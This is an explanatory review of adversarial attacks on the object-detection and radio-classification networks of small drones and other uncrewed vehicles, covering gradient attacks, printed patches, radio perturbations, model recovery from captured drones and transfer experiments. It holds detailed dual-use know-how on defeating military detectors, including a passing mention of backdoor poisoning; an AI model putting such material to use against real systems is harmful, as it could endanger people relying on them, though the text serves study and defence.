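# Adversarial attacks on the vision and radio-signal models of small uncrewed vehicles

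## What the models do on a small vehicle and where they are exposed

Small uncrewed vehicles are drones, ground robots and boats whose size tightly limits their weight, electrical power and onboard computing. Many of them carry neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples. Some of these networks find objects in camera images, and others label radio signals. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the input to such a network to make its output wrong. The alteration may be a printed pattern on the roof of a car, or a weak transmission that mixes with a genuine signal in the air.

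Researchers knew of the weakness long before small drones carried neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to search for such alterations, using the same calculus that trains the networks. Many later experiments used stored images or recordings. Their results carry over unevenly to a vehicle in the field, where there is also a lens, a radio receiver, motion, weather and sometimes an opponent who jams the vehicle's links.

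### From lens to steering command

Light passes through the lens and tiny colour filters to a sensor, which records a grid of brightness values. An image processor turns those values into an ordinary picture by filling in the missing colours, setting exposure and colour balance, suppressing noise and often compressing the result. Software then shrinks the picture to the size the network accepts. Most of these steps remove detail, so an attack that depends on fine detail works only if that detail remains after all of them.

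The picture goes to an object detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. Software discards boxes that score below a threshold and merges those that overlap. The detector can fail if a real object's score drops below the threshold, its label changes, its box shifts, or a box appears where there is no object.

*On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024) represents this chain as two functions. The sensor, $R$, turns the items on the ground, $X$, into an image, $I = R(X)$. The detector, $f$, turns the image into categories and boxes. A digital attack edits $I$ directly, whereas a physical attack changes something in $X$, and that change has to pass through $R$ before it can affect $f$. This extra step accounts for much of the gap between laboratory and field results.

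When the vehicle has to stay with one object, a tracker follows that object from frame to frame. An operator or a detector supplies the first box, and the tracker looks for the best match near the object's last position. A controller measures how far the box is from the centre of the picture and commands a turn, climb or descent to reduce the distance. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe the usual lower-level flight controller as two nested loops. The outer loop compares actual with desired position and outputs a velocity, and the inner loop converts that velocity into motor thrust while correcting for wind. Neither loop has information about what the box contains, so if the box is wrong, the vehicle still flies smoothly, but to the wrong place.

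The harm from an error also depends on how long it lasts. A drone flying at 15 metres per second with a camera running at 30 frames per second moves half a metre between frames, so a single bad frame usually does little harm, but an error that lasts two seconds affects 30 metres of flight. Because the vehicle's movement changes what the camera sees next, an error can grow, or it can fade as the view improves. Only a closed-loop test, in which the model's output moves the vehicle, can show which happens.

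The networks in this chain are small because they run on a small computer. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish start-up's attack drones, which run a small model on a palm-sized commercial computer with no outside communication. Chen and Chu say that such lightweight models are also easier to attack. This is plausible, but they assume it in their review and do not measure it.

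The models' tasks depend on the vehicle. On drones, detectors search the ground for people, vehicles and buildings, trackers keep one of them in view, and related matching software works out the drone's position by comparing the camera image with stored pictures of the terrain. Ground robots need to tell passable ground from obstacles. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, lists resupply and casualty evacuation among their jobs. On boats, detectors pick out other vessels, buoys and floating debris against constantly changing glare and waves.

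On remotely piloted drones, a person watching a video link did much of this recognition. Jamming made this unreliable, because a pilot who loses the link can no longer see what the drone sees. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of experts by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes the division of labour that followed, in which the operator brings the drone to the right area and, if contact then fails, onboard software searches for the target and steers towards it. In the survey, military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, but doesn't understand the situation as an operator would.

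When its radio link is jammed, a drone of this type depends instead on its camera and the neural network that processes the images. Jamming also cuts off the operator, the only person who might have noticed a wrong bounding box. UNN suggests that electronic warfare cannot, in a certain sense, confuse such a drone, which is fair for the radio link but not for the camera and network.

### From antenna to label

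Radio recognition starts with an antenna, which picks up everything within its frequency range at once: the signal of interest, other transmitters, reflections and noise. The receiver's front end filters out most unwanted frequencies, amplifies what remains and shifts it down to a frequency that electronics can sample. An analog-to-digital converter then measures the signal many thousands or millions of times a second.

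Each measurement yields a pair of numbers, I and Q, which give the signal's amplitude and phase at that instant. If I is 3 and Q is 4, the amplitude is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ and the phase is about 53 degrees. Some classifiers take a short run of these I/Q samples as input. Others take a spectrogram, an image of the signal's strength by time and frequency. Software makes one by cutting the run into short overlapping stretches and calculating the power at each frequency in each stretch. The usual spectrogram drops the phase. Because a spectrogram is an image, designers can reuse networks from computer vision, but they also inherit those networks' weaknesses.

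The last stage is a signals intelligence (SIGINT) classifier, which assigns the signal to one of the categories it learned in training. A modulation classifier identifies how the signal encodes its data. Other classifiers identify the protocol or the type of emitter, and some can even identify an individual transmitter from small manufacturing flaws in its electronics. On a vehicle, these labels help to find free channels, recognise a jammer, or tell an operator which radios and radars are nearby. Ground stations use the same models to recognise approaching drones by their control and video links.

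Unlike the camera chain's output, a label of this type seldom steers the vehicle directly, though it can come close. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) also lists parts of a passive radar seeker that homes on the emissions of air-defence radars. Russia has begun to fit the seeker to Geran-2 drones, which are larger than the vehicles treated here. The seeker does not need a neural network, since matching frequency and pulse timing against a stored list can do the same job.

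### How a small change produces a large error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs. The standard definition is an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the alteration and $f_\theta$ the network with its learned parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and chooses $\delta$ to increase it. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the alteration, measured, for example, as the largest change to any one pixel in an image or the total power added to a radio signal. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label instead reduces the loss for that label.

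A linear classifier, which only multiplies and adds, shows why small changes to an image can be enough to change a model's output. Suppose the classifier takes 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports "vehicle" when the total is above zero. A picture scores +2, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03, roughly eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by the full 0.03. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3, to −1, so the classifier no longer reports "vehicle".

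Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03, a hundred times less. A network that is accurate on noisy inputs may therefore still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) state this in general terms in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker who changes each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by up to $\varepsilon m n$, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs. They tested a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on altered ones. The alterations were large, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, but people could still read the digits.

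For deep networks they proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates in which direction each pixel would raise the loss and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

Later methods repeat smaller steps and bring the result back within the bound after each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks fail because they behave too much like the linear model. Their method is still used, but later work has undercut the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an image and its altered version do not lie in the same linear region of the network. The path between them crossed more boundaries between regions than a path in a random direction. The 10,000-pixel example helps explain why many tiny changes add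 up, but it poorly describes what happens inside a modern detector.

### From a calculation to an object in the world

An attacker outside the vehicle cannot normally edit the pixels in its camera, but can place an adversarial patch in view. This is a printed or painted pattern, optimised to make a vision model err. The patch is limited in the area it covers, but within that area the colours can change as much as the printer allows. People can easily see most patches, so the attacker aims to cause errors rather than to hide the change.

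Detectors are harder to fool in this way than classifiers that give one label to a whole image. According to NIST, this is because the attack has to defeat many candidate boxes of different sizes at once and keep working as the distance, angle, light and camera change.

To cope with those changes, researchers optimise over random transformations. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the approach as expectation over transformation. The attacker stops asking for the alteration that works best on one picture and asks for the one that works best on average:

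$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Each $t$ is a random change, such as a rotation or a dimmer light, drawn from a set $T$ meant to resemble real viewing conditions. The same work produced solid objects that fooled image classifiers from many viewpoints. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) adds camera properties, partial cover and deformation of the patch to the conditions a realistic set should include. The method's weak point is the choice of $T$, because a pattern that works on average over simulated daylight may have no effect in fog or from an altitude that nobody simulated.

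A universal perturbation is a single alteration that works on many inputs. This is useful against a moving vehicle, which takes a new picture many times a second and leaves no time to compute an alteration for each. NIST notes that such perturbations also carry over between networks of different design, which suggests that networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Universal perturbations also suit attacks on radio models, because an attacker cannot know the next stretch of signal in advance.

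All of this assumes that the attacker knows something about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate the gradient exactly, while a black-box attacker does not know its internals. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because an attacker can query an online service, observe the answers and search for an error, often with fewer than 1,000 queries. An opponent cannot query a drone in flight this way and can at best see whether it turned.

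The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it works on the real one. Its success depends on both models. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, digits altered to fool an ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate in a network trained on adversarial examples, while digits altered to fool the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate in the ordinary one. The ordinary network's error rate under direct white-box attack was 89.4%, so much of the effect was lost in transfer, even though the two networks were closely related and had learned the same task.

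### Three causes of the same mistake

When a drone misses a truck or flies at the wrong object, field reports often don't establish why. There are three quite different possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The most ordinary cause of error is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Snow, a new camera, an unfamiliar vehicle or a low sun can cause it without any action by an opponent. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the models on Russian and Ukrainian drones can carry out tasks they were trained for, but that people still have to modify and retrain them for new or complex surroundings. Such errors should be common wherever the front, the season or the equipment changes quickly.

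An opponent can also interfere by crude means such as nets, smoke, glare, decoys and radio noise. These remove or obscure the information that a model needs. They require no knowledge of the model, and they often defeat a human observer too.

In an optimised attack, the attacker calculates a pattern or signal against a model, or against a substitute for it, and that calculation causes the harm. Showing this requires a control, either a random pattern of the same size, colour and position or random noise of the same power. If the control does as much harm as the optimised version, the effect is concealment or jamming.

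Evidence from online fraud suggests that attackers prefer simple methods when those methods work. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. Online criminals and soldiers work under different constraints, so the finding does not settle what happens in war. It does mean that a report that a drone's model made an error is weak evidence of an optimised attack unless someone has recovered the pattern and tested it.

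### Exposure beyond the model

Bastian manages SABER, a DARPA programme that tests military AI systems by attacking them. He told SIGNAL Media that discussion of AI security has focused too much on the model. He listed the points where a system is exposed: its surroundings, which an opponent can rearrange; its sensors; the data pipeline; the communications and data links; the model during development; and the finished model as it processes an input. He also said there was no real way yet to quantify the risks.

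The list closely fits both the vision and radio chains. A patch or decoy is part of the surroundings. A bright light in the lens, or a strong transmission that overloads the radio's front end, affects the sensor before the neural network receives any input. A fault in resizing pictures or scaling I/Q samples occurs in the pipeline and can spoil the input to a sound model. Links matter even for a vehicle that recognises objects on board, because it may still receive its route, target category or a software update by radio.

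Development is the hardest stage to inspect from outside. NIST describes poisoning attacks, in which an attacker changes some of the training data or the model itself. Some leave a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in the input. Small vehicles often use models and data sets from elsewhere, so poisoning is as much a supply-chain risk as a battlefield one. NIST also lists energy-latency attacks, in which inputs make a network use more time or power. These are a nuisance on a large server, but on a vehicle with a small battery and a control loop that waits for the next bounding box, a slow answer may be as bad as a wrong one. This inference still needs to be tested on a real vehicle.

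### What a captured vehicle gives away

A vehicle that recognises objects without a radio link has to carry its model on board, and the enemy captures some vehicles. An opponent who can read the storage may recover the network's structure and parameters, the code that prepares its input, and the confidence threshold below which it ignores a detection. NIST would class this as gray-box knowledge, since the training data are missing. Their absence makes little difference to calculating an attack, because the gradient depends on the parameters and the attacker can supply new images. Capture also removes the limit on queries, since the opponent can test a copy of the model in the laboratory on any number of images, including images of ordinary nets and decoys, and see which ones it misses.

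The best-documented recovery of such a computer comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, where a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station on July 6, 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside. The computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, and Ukrainian specialists could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Some other drones failed to explode and were largely intact. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the modules from intact test drones were not encrypted either.

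Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) also lists the same family of module in the V2U drone, a camera-equipped Shahed-136 and the S-71M missile. The evidence for what the modules do is stronger in some cases than in others. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that readable code shows what a chip was doing, which the chip's presence alone does not prove. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only that the module in the missile may indicate the use of AI.

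Accounts of the Zaporizhzhia findings rest mainly on one investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts, so agreement among the accounts is not independent confirmation. Meduza points out that the newspaper's reporters saw and photographed modules from two other drones, and that their article does not show the wreckage from the fatal strike. The investigators described reading the software, but not the further step of building an adversarial example from a recovered network.

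Vehicles often carry a network in a compressed form prepared for one type of chip, so an analyst who captures a vehicle may have to rebuild the network before calculating gradients, even if it is not encrypted. Encryption adds another barrier, though a vehicle that starts without a link must be able to decrypt the model by itself. When the owner retrains the model for a new season or camera, its parameters change, and an attack built on the old copy becomes a transfer attack on the new model.

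## What camera geometry and radio physics predict

A printed pattern can affect a network only if it covers enough pixels, and an interfering radio signal only if it arrives with enough power and suitable timing. Both limits depend on distances, lenses and antennas, so anyone can calculate them without access to the model. The results are outer bounds on what an attack can do. A pattern that covers two pixels will do almost nothing, however well designed, but covering forty does not guarantee that it will work.

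### The pixels that a pattern covers

At range $R$, a camera with a horizontal field of view $\theta$ sees a strip of the world $2R\tan(\theta/2)$ wide and spreads it over the $N$ pixels of the image. A pattern of width $w$ that faces the camera therefore covers

$$n=\frac{N\,w}{2R\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels from side to side. For a 1 m pattern, an 80° lens and a detector input 640 pixels wide, this comes to about 381 divided by the range in metres.

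| Range | Pixels across the pattern | Pixels in a square pattern | Width of scene in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38 | about 1,450 | 2.6 cm |
| 50 m | 8 | about 58 | 13 cm |
| 200 m | 2 | about 4 | 52 cm |

Here $N$ is the width of the image in pixels after software has shrunk it for the network. Shrinking the image from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 reduces the pattern's width in pixels by two thirds. Some trackers instead crop a full-resolution window around the object, which leaves the pattern about 23 pixels wide at 50 m. With a 20° lens, the pattern would be 36 pixels wide at that distance even after shrinking. A claim that patches work "up to 50 metres" therefore means little unless it specifies the camera and how the software resizes or crops the image.

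The limit applies to physical attacks but not to digital ones. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used the same geometry to work out the size of vehicles filmed from 1 to 4.5 km away, then used software to add a faint alteration to the whole image. An alteration trained on vehicles at 1,500 m reduced the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, by a median of more than 95% at the other distances. In the example above, a 1 m printed pattern at 1,500 m would cover a quarter of a pixel. The network was vulnerable at that range, but only to someone with access to the camera or its data stream.

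Pixel count also limits detail. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light and one dark stripe, so at 50 m in the example, stripes much narrower than 13 cm blend into a uniform tone. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) built this limit into the design of simulated decals for vehicle roofs. The virtual camera had an 84° field of view and 1,280 pixels, so a 2 m decal covered about 71 pixels from 20 m up and 24 from 60 m. The digital design had 256 cells along each side. At the study's design resolution, about seven cells fell within the width of each pixel, so the camera could record only their average.

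In the simulation, the decal's success against a segmentation model, which assigns a category to every pixel, fell from 69% at altitudes of 19–30 m to 3.6% at 50–63 m. The decal was still more than 20 pixels wide at the higher altitudes, so a pattern can lose most of its effect while it is still large enough to see.

The pattern's changing size in the image is a further difficulty. As a drone flies from 50 m to 10 m away, the pattern grows fivefold. At 15 m/s this takes 2.7 seconds, or about 80 frames at 30 frames per second. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches were not effective when seen from a drone, and gives changes in scale as a likely reason. In simple resizing tests, the patch was extremely sensitive to scale, but these tests could not prove that scale caused the failure outdoors.

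### What blur, angle, printing and light remove

The pixel formula applies to sharp pictures, but a moving drone's pictures are often blurred. If the camera rotates by one degree during an exposure, the centre of the example image smears by about 7 pixels, whatever the range. That is nearly the width of a 1 m pattern at 50 m, and a drone turning at 100 degrees per second rotates that far in a hundredth of a second. Sideways flight causes more blur at close range. At 15 metres per second, the camera moves 15 cm in a hundredth of a second, which smears the pattern by about 6 pixels at 10 m but only about 1 at 50 m. Shrestha and colleagues' virtual camera was stationary for every picture, so their success rates don't account for motion blur.

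A flat pattern covers fewer pixels when seen at an angle. At an angle $\varphi$ from straight on, it shrinks by a factor of $\cos\varphi$ in one direction. If it lies on a roof and the drone keeps its altitude, the distance also grows by a factor of $1/\cos\varphi$. With the camera pointed at the pattern, its area in the image falls roughly as $\cos^3\varphi$, so at 60° it is an eighth of its overhead value. From an altitude of 50 m, the example pattern would shrink from 8 by 8 pixels to about 4 by 2.

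The simulated decals followed this trend. Their success against the segmentation model fell from 29% within 10° of overhead to zero beyond 60°, although the network's own sensitivity to angle may explain part of the decline. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports a similar pattern for printed patches at ground level, which worked well only when they faced the camera directly.

Printing narrows the range of colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the average colour strength had fallen by about 46%. Against one segmentation model, a decal restricted to these duller colours succeeded 12 percentage points more often than a decal designed with an idealised palette, but against another it did 12 points worse. The researchers tested whether the lower colour strength or the smaller number of colours explained the unexpected improvement against the first model,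 and neither did. The effect of a printer's limits on a network therefore seems hard to predict.

Bright light can also erase a pattern, because the sensor or image processor reaches its maximum value and different pale colours all become the same white. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that detection returned to its normal level when a patch was clipped in this way. Within the normal exposure range, lighting seems to matter less than geometry. The simulated decals' success rate varied only between 11% and 17% from morning to evening, though always in clear weather.

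### Comparing the pixel count with printed patterns

Experiments on images suggest roughly how many pixels a patch needs. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) found that patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels succeeded no more than half the time, while patches of 100 by 100 pixels succeeded over 90% of the time. In *TPatch* (2024), success against a detector jumped at 32 pixels and again at 64. With the example camera, a 1 m pattern spans 60 pixels at about 6 m and 32 pixels at 12 m. On these figures, the pattern should have little effect much beyond 12 m.

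An outdoor measurement does not fit that prediction well. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on car roofs and filmed them from roughly 40 m and 60 m up. The example camera would record each pattern as 11 by 8 pixels from 40 m and 8 by 5 pixels from 60 m. Yet the detector's average confidence fell to 20–34% of its normal value at 40 m and to 21–75% at 60 m.

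The comparison is loose, since a narrower lens or a higher-resolution image would give the pattern more pixels. Applying a threshold from one experiment to another is also flawed, because a roof pattern shrinks with the car. It covers the same share of the car at 60 m as at 10 m, and that share may matter as much as the pixel count. Some of the loss may also come from covering the roof. In Woo and Lee's software tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the optimised one.

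Woo and Lee found that strips laid around the car were the most effective arrangement in software but did worse than roof patterns in most of the outdoor tests. They suggest changes in viewpoint and small placement errors as causes. Another possible cause is that the strips were only 20 cm wide, which is about 2 pixels at 40 m with the example camera.

By contrast, the simulated roof decals covered plenty of pixels but had little effect on the detectors. For each of the four detectors, the failure rate with the optimised decal was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than with an ordinary design of the same size. Against the segmentation models, the same decal seen from nearly overhead succeeded between 1% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Geometry can't explain that range, because every model received the same images. A pixel count can rule out an attack at long range, but it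 can't predict how a particular trained network will respond at short range.

### Power at the radio receiver

Radio attacks have no equivalent of the pixel grid, and what matters first is relative strength. In free space a transmission spreads out over an ever larger sphere, so its power at the receiver falls with the square of the distance. Let the genuine transmitter have power $P_s$ at distance $d_s$, and the interfering one power $P_a$ at distance $d_a$. If they share a frequency and the antennas favour neither, the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) in decibels is

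$$\mathrm{SPR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_s}{P_a}+20\log_{10}\frac{d_a}{d_s}$$

With equal powers the first term is zero, and the ratio is 10 dB when $d_a/d_s=\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the genuine transmitter is 100 m from the receiver, the interfering one is then 316 m away. Each doubling of its distance weakens the perturbation by 6 dB. Near 0 dB the two signals are about equally strong, so the perturbation is no longer small. A much stronger perturbation can overload the receiver.

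Few real signal paths behave like free space. Near the ground, received power can fall with the fourth power of distance, and if it does so on both paths, 10 dB corresponds to a distance ratio of only 1.8. The two paths often differ, for example when a drone has a clear line to the receiver and a ground transmitter stands behind trees. A directional antenna also changes the ratio, because it receives one of the two signals more strongly.

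Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated radio paths from an attacker to a receiver, including the effects of distance, obstacles and reflections. Perturbations designed without accounting for the path failed to fool a modulation classifier. Either too little power reached the receiver, or the path changed the perturbation's phase so that it no longer pushed the classifier towards an error.

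### What motion does to phase and timing

A radio wave's phase makes one full turn for every wavelength it travels, which is 12.5 cm at 2.4 GHz. When a receiver moves at speed $v$, the phase of the perturbation relative to the genuine signal turns at a rate of

$$\Delta f=\frac{v}{\lambda}\left(\cos\alpha_a-\cos\alpha_s\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_s$ are the angles between the direction of flight and the directions of the interfering and genuine transmitters. If both lie in the same direction, the rate is zero. It is greatest when the receiver flies from one straight towards the other. At 15 metres per second it then reaches 240 turns per second, so the relative phase shifts by a quarter turn in about one millisecond.

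If an attacker perfectly aligns a perturbation against a linear classifier that takes I/Q samples, and the phase then turns by $\varphi$, the shift in the score is multiplied by $\cos\varphi$. At 60° half the effect remains, at 90° there is no effect, and at 180° the perturbation makes the correct label more certain. A neural network isn't linear, but a perturbation calculated from its gradient has the same weakness.

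Reflections can change the power ratio just as quickly. Copies of a signal that arrive by different routes can reinforce one another at one point and nearly cancel a few centimetres away, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second crosses half a wavelength in about 4 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues modelled the attacker's path with Rayleigh fading, a standard model of this effect, in which received power is at least 10 dB below its average about a tenth of the time. Distance alone changes the ratio much more slowly, since a drone at that speed moves only 1.5 cm in a millisecond.

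The phase is unstable for the attacker even when the receiver is parked, because separate transmitters run on separate clocks. At 2.4 GHz, a clock difference of one part in a million rotates the relative phase through 2,400 full cycles a second, ten times the rate caused by the flight in the example. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which concerns attacks on radar, lists clock drift, phase shifts from motion or mismatched oscillators, and noise as reasons finely tuned perturbations are likely to fail over the air.

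The phase may change very little within one input. The classifier that Kim and colleagues attacked took 128 samples at a time, which lasts about an eighth of a millisecond at a million samples a second. In that time, the flight described above shifts the phase by at most 11°. The perturbation keeps its shape, but its phase relative to the signal differs from one input to the next.

A perturbation that arrives a few samples late adds each change to the wrong sample, so many of the small effects that should add up cancel out. To calculate a perturbation for a particular stretch of signal, an attacker must first receive that stretch. The route from the genuine transmitter through the attacker to the receiver is never shorter than the direct one, so the perturbation arrives late even if the calculation takes no time. The attacker can avoid this delay only where the signal is predictable, as in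 the fixed sequence that opens each packet in some protocols.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, likewise judge it impractical to compute a perturbation for each packet over real radio links, so they turn to universal perturbations. In their software tests, perturbations computed for each packet misled the classifier almost every time, even at 40 dB weaker than the signal. Universal perturbations of the same strength succeeded only about 80% of the time on one type of network and 60% on the other.

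### Comparing the radio prediction with a transmission

Radio physics predicts that a perturbation that needs exact timing will mostly fail over the air, while one that tolerates timing shifts may survive if it reaches the receiver with enough power. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) tested the second prediction in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*. They transmitted a universal perturbation, designed to tolerate timing shifts, against five object detectors that find drone signals in spectrograms. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, the detectors missed between 71.5% and 99.9% of the target drone's signals. The attack raised one detector's miss rate from 1% to 99.9%.

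Spectrograms help explain why phase did not ruin the attack. The perturbation brightens any spectrogram cell that holds little genuine signal, whatever the perturbation's phase. If a cell also holds a genuine signal 10 dB stronger than the perturbation, the effect depends on their relative phase and ranges from 3.3 dB darker to 2.4 dB brighter.

The experiment did not test the distance formula. All the drones were 3 m from the receiving antenna. With equal transmit powers, the formula would put the interfering transmitter about 9.5 m from the antenna, but Gazit and colleagues instead adjusted its power to match their software tests. The fixed positions also excluded the rapid fading that occurs in flight. No calculation of received power could have predicted the difference between the five detectors, since the same perturbation made four of them miss at least 90% of the target's signals and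 the fifth miss 71.5%.

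## Experiments with recorded aerial images and printed patterns

Most experiments on aerial detectors use recorded pictures. Researchers add a pattern in software, run the detector and count the objects it no longer finds. This method is inexpensive and allows an exact comparison of the same picture with and without the pattern. Few teams have printed a pattern, put it on a vehicle and filmed it from above. Their results range from nearly the full effect measured in software to no effect.

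### A faint overlay on every frame

Van Lier and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, worked entirely in software. They trained YOLOv3, a fast object detector from 2018, to find vehicles in a public collection of test videos. The videos show seven military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV at 1,000 to 5,000 m, and the experiments used those filmed at up to 4,500 m. The researchers used full knowledge of the trained network to calculate a single faint overlay, which they added to every frame.

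The overlay for vehicles at 1,500 m reduced the detector's average precision by 78% to 100% when applied to infrared video from seven other distances. The median of the seven listed reductions is 90%, although the paper's abstract gives more than 95%. The largest percentage reductions are the least informative. At 4,500 m the detector scored only 0.10 out of 1 before the attack, so its score could fall by at most 0.10. The drop from 0.86 to 0.09 at 1,000 m is much stronger evidence that the overlay works on vehicles of a different apparent size.

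Vehicle type affected the results mainly in visible light. An overlay calculated from an infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV lowered the scores for the other seven vehicles by 94% to 100% in daytime infrared and by 78% to 99% in night-time infrared. In visible light, the reductions ranged from 55% for an armoured personnel carrier to 96% for the pickup.

Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 m across, so every video shows it from all sides and at changing positions in the frame. The overlay worked across whole videos, which suggests that it works regardless of the vehicle's orientation or position. However, the study doesn't report separate scores for front, side and rear views, so the overlay may be less effective from some angles than the averages suggest.

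Random noise as strong as the overlay lowered the detector's score by less than 1%, and a scrambled copy of the overlay lowered it by 16%. Most of the overlay's effect therefore came from the arrangement of its pixels. Strength also mattered, since an overlay half as strong left the detector with two thirds of its normal score in a preliminary test.

An attacker who reaches the camera's data stream would still risk discovery. The overlay makes every detection disappear, including those of ordinary cars and people that an operator expects to see. It also adds fine detail that a lens would not normally produce, and van Lier and colleagues point out that this could make the compressed video files larger.

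### Transfer between detectors

The TNO experiment also shows that an attack can be much weaker on a network other than the one it was calculated for. The researchers trained three copies of YOLOv3 from the same starting parameters, one each for visible-light, daytime infrared and night-time infrared video. An overlay lowered average precision by a mean of 75% to 97% on the copy it was calculated for, but by only 2% to 42% on the others. Because the type of image changed along with the network, the experiment can't show which change protected the detector.

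In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) pasted patches onto aerial pictures of aircraft. One pattern could hide several types of aircraft from the detector even though it was small compared with them, while noise patches of similar size had a much smaller effect. The researchers left tests on other detectors and on real aircraft for later.

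Two later studies from the Beijing Institute of Technology took up parts of that agenda, also using a collection of aircraft pictures. In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed sensitivity to scale by optimising a single patch over a continuous range of sizes. They report a high success rate at hiding aircraft from YOLOv3 and two versions of its successor, YOLOv5. Resizing a patch in software is a milder test than flying higher, which also changes the blur, the haze and often the angle.

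The other Beijing study, *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), measured how well patches transfer between models. Its patches caused YOLOv8, a later detector in the same line, to miss aircraft or report objects that weren't there. The average success rate was 78.86%, and it stayed above 65% when the researchers moved patches from one variant of YOLOv8 to another. These variants are closely related, so the result is weak evidence of how the patches would perform against a detector with a different design.

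Shrestha and colleagues tested their simulated roof decals more widely, optimising each against one detector and one segmentation model and then trying it on nine other models. Similarity between models was a poor guide to how well a decal would transfer. One decal succeeded on 13% of vehicles against SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model it was built for, but on only 2% against SegFormer-B2, a larger version of the same design. It succeeded on 77% against DeepLabv3, which has a different design and was not used in the optimisation. An ordinary decal of the same size succeeded on 17% against DeepLabv3. The researchers note that DeepLabv3 was unusual in the share of vehicles it recognised without a decal, so the 77% may overstate how well the attack transfers. Still, an attacker who tests a patch only on a substitute model has little basis for predicting how well it will work on the real one.

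### Two scenes and three cars

The most detailed outdoor figures come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), by Du, Chen and colleagues at two Australian universities. They printed optimised patterns on paper, put them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars on a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 m. The detector was YOLOv3, which they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars.

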